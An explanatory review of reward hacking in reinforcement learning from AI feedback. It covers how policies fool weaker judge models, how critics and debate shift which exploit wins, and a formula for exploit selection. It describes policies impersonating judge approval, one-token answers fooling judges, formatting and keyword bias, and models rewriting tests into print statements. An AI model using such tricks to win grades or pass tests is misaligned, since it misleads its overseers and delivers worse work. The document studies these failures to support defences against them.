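# Reward hacking against a weaker judge model, and how critics change which exploit is found

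## Training a model on another model's verdicts

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, trains one language model on another's verdicts. The model in training, called the policy, answers questions. A second model, called the judge, grades each answer, and the policy's weights are then updated to make well-graded answers more likely. The judge's weights normally stay frozen, so flaws in its grading persist throughout training. Reward hacking occurs when the policy learns to get good grades through these flaws while its answers get no better or get worse. The risk is greater when the judge is less capable than the policy. One proposed remedy is to add a critic, a model that argues against each answer before the judge grades it, but a critic can also win verdicts by unfair means.

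### Verdicts and checkable answers

Much reinforcement learning for language models maximises some version of this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward. The second term is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model, usually the policy before this stage of training. Some experimenters leave the penalty out. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the case where $r$ comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution. In RLAIF, $r$ comes from the judge, and the rest of the formula can stay the same.

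In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tried two ways to turn a judge's verdicts into a reward. In the older method, the judge picks the better answer in each of many pairs, and a separate reward model learns to predict those picks and then scores the policy. That reward model learns from the starting policy's answers, so it becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Direct RLAIF uses no separate reward model. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average rating weighted by the probability the judge gives to each number, $\sum_i i\,P(i\mid y,x)$, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Accept-or-reject verdicts also work. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) drew eight verdicts on each answer and used the share in favour as the reward, so six out of eight gave 0.75.

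The early results were good. Human raters preferred summaries from Lee and colleagues' RLAIF model to those from a baseline without preference training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human preferences. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But the judge in that comparison was much larger than the policy. With a judge the same size as the policy, the rate was still 68%, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about how well a judge works once the policy has become more capable than it is.

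A program that checks answers would avoid the judge's mistakes and is usually the better choice where one exists, but most tasks have no such program. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton that shares its title with the DeepMind paper, gives the example of a coding agent. Tests can show that the agent's code runs, but not that anyone will be able to maintain it. Writing quality and open-ended research are even harder to test. People can't check the answers at scale either, because a single attempt at a long task may run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to grade the next, which would make the weaker judge a normal part of training.

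Under RLVR, a checker that looks only at the final answer will reward a lucky guess with invented working, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Rigid programs also often fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, so developers sometimes give a language model the reference answer and ask it whether the policy's answer matches, which blurs the boundary between RLVR and RLAIF. Although this judge has a much easier job than DeepMind's, which saw the question and the policy's solution but never the reference, it can still go badly wrong.

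Most of the experiments use mathematics or code, where RLVR would have worked well. The experimenters keep the known answers, the ground truth, out of the reward and use them only to measure how often the policy's answers are correct. Without the known answers, nobody could tell whether a policy had improved or had only learned to get favorable verdicts from the judge.

### What makes a judge weaker

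A judge is weaker here if it is worse at the task than the policy is or soon becomes. Experimenters create this gap in several ways, and a result from one may not hold for another.

The most direct way to get a weaker judge is to use a smaller or older model. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and passed it after a little training, so the judge was not the weaker model at first. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead used public benchmark rankings to gauge the gap in ability, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing before judges that ranged from GPT-5.2 down to models with a few billion parameters. Rankings measure the gap on any particular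 question only roughly, but they reflect a broad range of abilities, including persuasion.

In one set of runs, the DeepMind team also weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge kept the same weights and knowledge, but it could no longer work through the problem and compare results, so it depended more on what the policy had written.

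The judge may instead lack information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses reading-comprehension questions about an article that the arguing models could see and the judge could not. The arguing models could quote from it, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the same model fills every role and only access to the text differs.

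This last gap is the easiest to close, because one verified quotation can give the judge the information it was missing. No quotation will enable a small model to follow a proof that is beyond its ability. The 2024 DeepMind experiments are consistent with this: judges who could not see the article did better after hearing both sides than when answering unaided, but results were mixed on tasks where everyone had the same information. Success with a hidden article is therefore weak evidence about a judge that cannot follow the mathematics.

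### Errors, exploits and reward hacking

One of the DeepMind transcripts contains a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter in a pile. During the day, a boss adds nine letters to the top of the pile, in the order 1 to 9. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. The policy answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are finished, and including those cases brings the total to 704. The judge reviewed the policy's argument, repeated its assumption and accepted the answer.

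A single verdict that passes a wrong answer is an error called a false acceptance. A verdict that fails a right answer is a false rejection. Every judge makes both kinds of error before training begins.

An exploit is a way of answering that repeatedly wins a favorable verdict without deserving it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted only the word "Solution" as the answer to a range of questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, had the reference answer each time and still marked the word correct on 69% of the problems in a multi-subject benchmark. The trick can carry over from one question to the next because it requires no knowledge of the question.

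Reward hacking happens when training finds an exploit and builds on it, so that the policy learns to cause wrong verdicts. A single wrong verdict doesn't qualify. Zhao and colleagues found their exploit by accident, when a training run against that same Qwen judge collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly openers such as "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding them.

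A judge can have a glaring weakness that a policy never exploits during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used one judge that accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems. They trained a small policy against it for 300 steps, and only five of 76,800 answers fell into any of the 14 families of empty answer they were tracking. No hacking occurred because the policy almost never produced anything the judge could wrongly reward. Their formula for predicting which exploit takes hold starts from this observation. They counted a family as exploited only once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen at least five percentage points above its starting level at two checks in a row, which excluded errors the judge made from the outset.

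The same caution applies to the letter puzzle, which comes from more than halfway through a run. We can't tell from that one transcript whether the policy had learned to mislead or had just gotten a hard problem wrong, so the evidence comes from the trend across many answers.

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ slightly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also requires the policy to end up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. If a policy climbs from 60% accuracy to 72% and then slides to 65% while its reward keeps rising, it has not hacked the reward under the stricter definition, because it is still more accurate than when it started.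 Studies of judges would generally call the slide reward hacking. The looser usage suits them because someone without the correct answers can't know to stop training at 72%.

### Measuring the judge

To follow the trend, Kenton and colleagues treat the judge as a classifier and compute the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the ground truth. Let $TP$ be the number of right answers the judge accepts, $TN$ the wrong answers it rejects, $FP$ the wrong answers it accepts and $FN$ the right answers it rejects. Then

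$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\times TN-FN\times FP}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)\,(TN+FP)\,(TP+FP)\,(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Some invented figures illustrate the measure. One column describes 100 answers from early in training, and the other describes 100 answers from the same policy late in training. Each accepted answer earns one reward point.

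| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted ($TP$) | 54 | 54 |
| Right, rejected ($FN$) | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong, accepted ($FP$) | 12 | 36 |
| Wrong, rejected ($TN$) | 28 | 9 |
| Accuracy of the policy | 60% | 55% |
| Reward | 66% | 90% |
| Judge MCC | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Before, the coefficient is $(54\times28-6\times12)/\sqrt{60\times40\times66\times34}$, or 1440/2321, which is 0.62. After, it is $(54\times9-1\times36)/\sqrt{55\times45\times90\times10}$, or 450/1492, which is 0.30. The policy gives five fewer right answers per hundred, but its reward has risen by 24 points, so anyone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

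MCC also falls when the judge rejects too many right answers, which matters once a critic is added. Suppose 60 of the 100 answers are right, as before, but a critic has persuaded the judge to reject most answers, so that it accepts only 24 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Reward drops to 28% and MCC falls to 0.33, while accuracy stays at 60%.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in practice as a judge MCC that falls as training goes on. This is reasonable, but MCC can also fall when the policy improves without hacking. For example, the judge in the first column accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If those rates stay fixed while the policy improves until 90 answers in 100 are right, MCC falls from 0.62 to 0.49 because few wrong answers are left for the judge to catch. A falling MCC is good evidence of hacking when accuracy has also stalled or dropped, and weak evidence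 otherwise.

### Critics, debate and best-of-n

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of training models by having them argue. Two models receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and both models learn by playing against copies of themselves. The proposal relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Debate is used here as a training method, so the trained model can answer questions without an opponent.

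Recent experiments use a language model as the judge of an exchange between a proposer and a critic. The proposer answers the question, and in the critique round the critic argues against that answer. Some versions add a rebuttal round, in which the proposer replies. The judge then decides whether the original answer was right. The DeepMind study calls the proposer Alice and the critic Bob. If Alice's reward is $r$, Bob's is $1-r$, and both use the same weights with different instructions. The natural comparison is judge-only training, where the judge sees only Alice's answer. In either case, only Alice's first answer is useful after training, so a critic helps only if training with it improves that answer, regardless of the quality of its own arguments.

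Full training runs are expensive, and best-of-n offers a cheaper approximation. The experimenter samples $n$ answers to a question and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A larger $n$ means stronger selection for whatever the judge likes, true or not. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in its 2026 post *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, draws a large pool of answers once and calculates the effect of each $n$ from that. If the pool holds $N$ answers with distinct scores, ranked from 1 (lowest) to $N$ (highest), the answer at rank $k$ comes out on top with probability

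$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

In a pool of 50, the answer the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of being selected when $n$ is 1 and an 18% chance when $n$ is 10. If that answer is persuasive but wrong, accuracy falls as $n$ rises, even without any training.

The method can only choose among answers the untrained model already gives. It also handles each question separately, whereas in reinforcement learning a trick that is rewarded on one question becomes more likely on all the others.

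## How optimisation picks one exploit over another

There are usually several ways to fool a weak judge, but training rarely makes all of them common. Which exploit spreads depends on how often the policy already produces it, how much more readily the judge accepts it than honest work, how many questions it works on, and how strong the optimisation is. A short formula combines most of these factors and shows why a defence against one exploit can spread another.

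### The selection formula

The training objective given earlier has two parts, a reward and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. To find out which answers come out ahead, sort the policy's answers into kinds: correct answers, plainly wrong answers, and one kind for each exploit. Let $p_k$ be the share of answers that are of kind $k$ before training. Let $r_k$ be the kind's pass rate, meaning the fraction of those answers that the judge accepts. The best new shares $q_k$ are the ones that maximise

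$$\sum_k q_k r_k-\beta\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one kind to another gains nothing. That requires $r_k-\beta\ln(q_k/p_k)$ to have the same value for every kind, and solving for $q_k$ gives

$$q_k=\frac{p_k\,e^{r_k/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

Each kind's new share is proportional to its old share times exp(pass rate / β). A smaller β weakens the penalty, which makes optimisation stronger.

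It helps to compare an exploit $k$ with correct answers, $c$:

$$\frac{q_k}{q_c}=\frac{p_k}{p_c}\,e^{(r_k-r_c)/\beta}$$

The starting shares enter only as a ratio, while the gap in pass rates sits in an exponent that grows as β shrinks. Under weak optimisation a common kind of answer keeps its head start. Under strong enough optimisation the kind with the higher pass rate always overtakes it. An exploit with a higher pass rate than correct answers draws level with them when

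$$\beta=\frac{r_k-r_c}{\ln(p_c/p_k)}$$

The formula assumes that all answers of one kind are equally likely to pass, that pass rates stay fixed, and that training runs to the optimum. Real runs meet none of these conditions exactly. Runs without the penalty have no β, but training longer has a similar effect to lowering β. In the simplest model of training, each kind's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the amount by which its pass rate exceeds the current average. After time $t$ the shares follow the same formula, with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. So β can stand for optimisation pressure in general, whether from a weak penalty or a long run.

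### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a policy gives four kinds of answer. Some are correct and some are plainly wrong. A few are confident shortcuts, which skip the hard step and get the answer wrong. One in a thousand is a wrong answer containing a line written as if the judge had already approved it. Kenton and colleagues saw their policy learn this last trick in practice.

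| | Starting share | Pass rate | Share at β = 0.13 | Share at β = 0.05 | Share at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 0.80 | 88% | 78% | 6% |
| Plainly wrong | 35% | 0.30 | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Confident shortcut | 4.9% | 0.85 | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| Impersonating the judge | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.6% | 5% | 87% |
| Average reward | 63% | | 80% | 82% | 96% |

Moderate optimisation nearly eliminates the plainly wrong answers and raises accuracy from 60% to 88%. With further optimisation, accuracy falls to 78% and then to 6%, while reward rises throughout.

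The main exploit also changes as β falls. At β = 0.05, shortcuts outnumber impersonations by more than three to one, so someone reading a sample of answers would probably conclude that shortcuts were the problem. Impersonation becomes more common than the shortcut at a β of about 0.033, and more common than correct answers at about 0.028. An audit partway through a run shows which exploit is common at that point, but a different one may dominate by the end.

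Adding a critic that points out impersonation whenever it occurs cuts that exploit's pass rate from 0.98 to 0.10. At β = 0.02, the share of correct answers rises from 6% to 50%, but the shortcut accounts for the other 50%, and at β = 0.01 it accounts for 92%. This is called displacement, where one exploit becomes more common because a defence has made another less rewarding. The critic still helps, but it only delays the collapse. Correct answers now remain the most common kind until β falls to about 0.020 rather than 0.028.

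Suppose the critic also learns to expose the shortcut, so that the shortcut's pass rate falls to 0.60. At β = 0.01, nearly all answers are then correct, and stronger optimisation would only increase their share. But critics can also attack correct answers. If bad critiques lead the judge to reject more of these, and their pass rate drops from 0.80 to 0.55, the shortcut's pass rate is again 0.05 higher than that of correct answers. Its share of answers therefore returns to 92%, the same as before the critic learned to expose it.

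Strong optimisation is therefore safe only if correct answers have a higher pass rate than every exploit the policy can reach. More optimisation then increases accuracy. If any exploit has a higher pass rate, enough optimisation will replace correct answers with exploits, however rare that exploit was at the start.

A benchmark of ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well a judge will perform when a policy trains against it. On the answers the policy gave before training, cutting the pass rate of impersonation from 0.98 to 0.10 raises the judge's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because only one answer in a thousand is an impersonation. At β = 0.02, the same change determines whether the policy is right 6% or 50% of the time.

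### Selection by best-of-n

The best-of-n formula given earlier for single answers also works for kinds of answer. Suppose the judge gives each answer a score equal to the pass rate of its kind. Let $F_k$ be the starting share of all kinds that score as high as $k$ or lower, and let $F_k^-$ be the share of kinds that score strictly lower. The chance that the kept answer is of kind $k$ is then

$$(F_k)^n-(F_k^-)^n$$

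With the starting shares above and no critic, correct answers take 81% at $n=3$. At $n=10$ they fall back to 60%, and the shortcut has 39%. The shortcut has 90% at $n=100$, and impersonation leads only at $n=1000$, with 63%.

Impersonation appears so late because best-of-n can multiply any kind of answer's share by at most $n$. An exploit that starts at one answer in a thousand can't exceed 1% when $n$ is 10, even if the judge gives it a perfect score. Best-of-n also uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of the gap between them doesn't matter. A shortcut that scored 0.801 would do as well as one that scored 0.85, whereas under the penalised objective the share of the 0.801 shortcut would hardly grow.

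Best-of-n is therefore good at revealing common exploits but not rare ones. When Arcadia Alignment optimised answers against a judge alone, accuracy on coding questions fell even though $n$ never exceeded 10. This suggests that persuasive wrong answers to those questions were already fairly common without any training to encourage them. The group scored answers using the probabilities the judge assigned to its verdict, because a handful of yes-or-no verdicts would have left many answers tied for the top score.

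The rise and fall of accuracy was known before these experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and starting policies. The large model's score followed $d(a-bd)$ under best-of-n and $d(a-b\ln d)$ under reinforcement learning, where the constants $a$ and $b$ depended on the smaller model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and then declines. The paper also found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, which fits the use of β as a general measure of pressure.

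Their reward models returned only a number, whereas today's judges can reason in text before they decide. The curves also describe the average score, so they show how far a policy can be optimised before results get worse, but not what it has learned to do. Two policies with the same curve could rely on different exploits and need different defences.

### Where training starts

Under the formula, any exploit with a starting share above zero can eventually take over. In practice, though, a policy learns only from the answers it gives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a theoretical post, argues more generally that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. This is why the policy trained by Lyu, Zhao and Qin never exploited the lone "{".

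Suppose one answer in a thousand impersonates the judge, and training samples eight answers to each question. Fewer than 1% of questions will produce an impersonation, but a thousand questions will produce about eight, and training can build on those successes. An equally rare trick that works on only one question will most likely never come up.

Even after a rare exploit appears, it grows slowly at first. In a simple policy with one adjustable preference for each kind of answer, ordinary gradient training changes that preference in proportion to $p_k(r_k-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. At the start of the worked example, the push towards correct answers is nearly 300 times as strong as the push towards impersonation, although impersonation has the higher pass rate. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post on how a model's starting point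 shapes later training, lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" as the first of its main ideas. Common answers therefore have a larger advantage in a short run than the formula implies. It is also risky to conclude from a successful short run that a judge is safe, because an exploit can spend much of a run growing from one answer in ten thousand to one in a hundred.

The formula suggests that making exploits rarer before reinforcement learning begins, for example through supervised training on honest answers, would help less than developers might hope. Making impersonation ten times rarer at the start lowers the β at which it overtakes correct answers from 0.028 to 0.021, while halving the gap in pass rates lowers it to 0.014. Making a behaviour so rare that it never appears in training would help much more, but it's hard to be sure that it won't appear in millions of samples.

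### How many questions an exploit works on

The pass rate in the formula is an average over questions. Suppose a trick passes 98% of the time on the questions where it works and 30% of the time elsewhere. If the policy uses it everywhere, it must work on about 74% of questions to match the 0.80 pass rate of correct answers. A policy that can tell which questions the trick suits can benefit from it even if it works on fewer questions, because the policy can answer the rest honestly. But that policy must also learn when to use the trick, which is unnecessary for a trick that works everywhere.

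Exploits and mathematical skills learned on some questions can also carry over to others, and Kenton and colleagues have suggestive evidence that exploits do so more readily. They repeated their training on a random 20% of the problems, with all other settings unchanged. Under RLVR, reward on the training problems rose faster than with the full dataset, but reward and accuracy on held-out problems were lower, the usual sign of overfitting. Judge-only training gave similar results. Its training reward rose faster, while its held-out reward rose more slowly after an initial period and its held-out accuracy was worse.

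Shrinking the dataset opened a wide gap between training and held-out reward under RLVR, but only a modest one under judge-only training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge, or to hack it, generalises more easily than learning to solve problems correctly. They suggest this is because a judge's errors may be much the same across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each one. If they are right, a policy could learn to exploit the judge on a fairly small number of hackable questions and then do the same on all the rest.

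The result fits that explanation, but memorisation could account for some of it. An answer checker gives full reward for a memorised final answer, and a smaller dataset is easier to memorise. A judge that never sees the reference answer should be less likely to reward a memorised number with poor working. RLVR might then show the wider gap even if exploits generalised no better than mathematical skill. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in their full-data runs, where they say they don't understand why RLVR's gap is larger. A cleaner test would train a policy on one area of mathematics and measure false acceptances in another.

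*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that change how common a model's traits become during reinforcement learning. It is meant to bring testable numbers to a debate that has mostly relied on qualitative arguments, and the team verified it across several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

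Reward-seeking here means working out what the grader will accept and supplying it, which is broader than any single exploit. Impersonating one particular judge may stop working when the judge changes, but a policy that reasons about each new grader can look for exploits that work on it. Varied training could therefore remove narrow exploits while strengthening the general habit of looking for them.

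*Physics of RL*, a post built on a toy mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training, provided the training is diverse enough. The boundary between dominating and not dominating is close to a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor. A comment on the post adds that what the policy learns in one environment must carry over to others. It also points out that some strategies improve faster with practice than others, which the formula above leaves out. Both clumsy exploits and honest work may have a low pass rate today and a high one after a hundred steps.

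Evidence from large models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking that this method can detect. Neither experiment varied the diversity of training, so the central prediction needs a more direct test.

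### When honest work pays too little

The worked example assumes that a policy can give correct answers more often at will. A policy can't do this on hard questions, so optimisation can favour an exploit even when the judge accepts nearly every correct answer.

Wu and Tang (2026) studied a clear case of this in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models also had permission to overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it. The study used no judge model, so it provides no evidence about persuasion, but the competition between honest work and an exploit is the same.

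Many answers tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but most failed because the new tests still contained real checks that the model's own program didn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models tried to solve the problems instead, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements. This worked, and it dominated the rest of training. Wu and Tang call this a rebound and saw it in both models and with all five random seeds.

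They suggest that attempts at honest solving may have indirectly taught the models what a passing output looks like. A simpler possibility follows from the selection formula. Rewriting with checks and rewriting with print statements are separate exploits with very different success rates. If the print version was present but rare at the start, it would have needed time to grow, and total rewriting would have dipped while the failing version with checks died out. Counting both as "test rewriting" would make the print version's steady growth look like a change of strategy.

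Wu and Tang have better evidence about the cause of the rebound. They suspected that correct solutions were bringing in too little reward, so they first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving problems honestly and never returned to rewriting the tests, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. Next they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update of the weights. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models turned to successful test rewriting sooner. The second experiment is more convincing because switching to easier problems changes many things at once, while the limit weakens only what the policy learns from correct solutions.

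The worked example needs a correction to allow for this. A policy can choose to attempt a question honestly, but some of its attempts will be wrong. If a fraction $s$ of honest attempts are right, their average pass rate is

$$0.80s+0.30(1-s)=0.30+0.50s$$

At the start of the example, about 63% of honest attempts are right, which gives them an average pass rate of 0.62. The critic had lowered the shortcut's pass rate to 0.60, so honest attempts are only just ahead. On harder questions, where perhaps 20% of honest attempts are right, their average is 0.40 and the shortcut is well ahead. The judge still accepts correct answers more often than shortcuts, but the policy doesn't yet produce enough correct answers for honest attempts to score higher.

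On questions the policy can't reliably solve, the condition for safety is stricter: honest attempts, including wrong answers, must pass more often than every exploit within reach. Suppose a critic becomes better at catching ordinary mistakes, so the judge accepts only 10% of plainly wrong answers. Honest attempts on those harder questions then pass just 24% of the time, which gives the policy even more reason to use the shortcut unless the critic has also become better at exposing it.

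## How the judge's weaknesses shape the exploit

The pass rates in the selection formula depend on the judge, so a different judge should change both how far hacking goes and which exploit wins. In experiments without a critic, policies exploit weak judges sooner and more often than strong ones, which clearly supports the first prediction. The evidence that the judge changes which exploit wins is less consistent, because that also depends on the task and on what the policy already tends to write.

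### Weak and strong graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Some runs used medical questions and others used science questions. Each question had a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for it. The judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

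The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and it had no influence on the reward. Every 25 steps, the team calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Overall, the weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong judge.

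The flat rate under the strong judge may not reflect reward hacking. Newly credited criteria include many borderline cases, where a verdict can flip from one checkpoint to the next, and without a rising trend there is little sign that the policy was learning to cause the mistakes. The panel may also have made some of the mistakes, since on a separate set of answers the strong judge matched human experts about as well as the panel members did.

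The evidence against the weak judge is firmer. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained against the strong judge improved until step 350 and stayed near that level. The team did only one training run per setting, so chance differences between runs remain a concern.

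They also repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 points. This is slightly surprising if hacking depends on the gap in ability between policy and judge, as Kenton and colleagues suggest. Wang (2026) tested that idea in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using two small policies and eight judges in 12 pairings. The policies solved grade-school math problems, and the judges never saw the reference answers.

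Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less (rank correlation −0.69). At one extreme, with a one-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept every answer. At the other, with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%.

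The gap in ability predicted the pace less well. In one planned comparison, a pairing with a wider gap in the judge's favour gave way 2.6 times sooner than a pairing with a narrower gap and a better judge, though a wider gap should have helped it hold out longer. This doesn't settle the matter for judges weaker than the policy, because all but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy, and the exception solved about as many problems as its policy. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge. Size alone was a poor guide, since judges of seven or eight billion parameters from three model families differed widely in how deeply the policy fooled them.

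Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the mistake. The mix of reasons was nearly the same for the stronger and weaker judges, and it barely changed during training. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related but imprecise claim.

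These categories are broad, however. They describe ways of misapplying a checklist, and the language model that explained each mistake was told not to mention content. Two policies could therefore write very different answers and still produce the same mix of mistake categories. The result shows that weak and strong judges make mistakes at similar points in a rubric, which is useful to know when writing one, but it doesn't show that the policies learned the same exploit.

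### Hacking a rubric that the judge applies correctly

A better judge also makes gaps in the rubric more important. A policy can meet every criterion and still write a poor answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare medical answers from a policy before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78% when it didn't.

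The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. This fits the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting, and only 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer about a drug, but not every false statement that might appear beside them. A policy can therefore raise its reward by adding claims, some of which will be wrong.

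The panel's instructions may have exaggerated the reversal. The models were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. This is sensible for judging medical answers, but it penalizes the habit that the rubric encouraged.

Training reduced overall quality less under the stronger judge. On a seven-point scale, the medical score fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one, while the science score fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Reducing the remaining loss requires a better rubric, because even a judge that applies an incomplete rubric perfectly will reward the wrong answers.

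### Which weakness a policy finds

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a formatting exploit that Su found by accident while comparing four reward mixes on four models, 16 runs in all. In 12 of the runs, GPT-4o provided at least part of the reward by grading answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset against a reference answer. In one run, Qwen3-4B's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had never trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95% after about 400 steps.

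The policy had started to write longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections titled "Key context", but it hadn't learned more facts. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. (Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the earlier peak.) Five rounds of regrading gave almost identical scores, so voting among repeated verdicts from the same judge would not have helped.

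To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure answers from several models without changing their content. Scores for the models that hadn't hacked rose by 7 to 13 points. The hacked model's answers already had this structure, so it should have gained little. It lost 4 points on HotpotQA but gained 10 on SimpleQA, about as much as the others. The result was clearer in a second test with a different reformatting model, where the other models gained 12 to 17 points and the hacked model lost 1 to 5. GPT-4o evidently favours structured answers, although the reformatting models could also have added a few correct facts.

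Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, measured style bias in five judge models and found values from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown formatting over plain prose. Bias from the order of the answers was never above 0.04. Llama and two Gemini judges preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Padding an answer would therefore raise the reward from some judges and lower it from others, which suggests that the choice of judge can change the exploit. However, Soumik tested fixed pairs of answers and didn't train a policy against any of these judges.

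A judge's preferences can be even narrower. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimiser found that the judge heavily weighted certain keywords. It then had the model open every explanation with boilerplate full of them.

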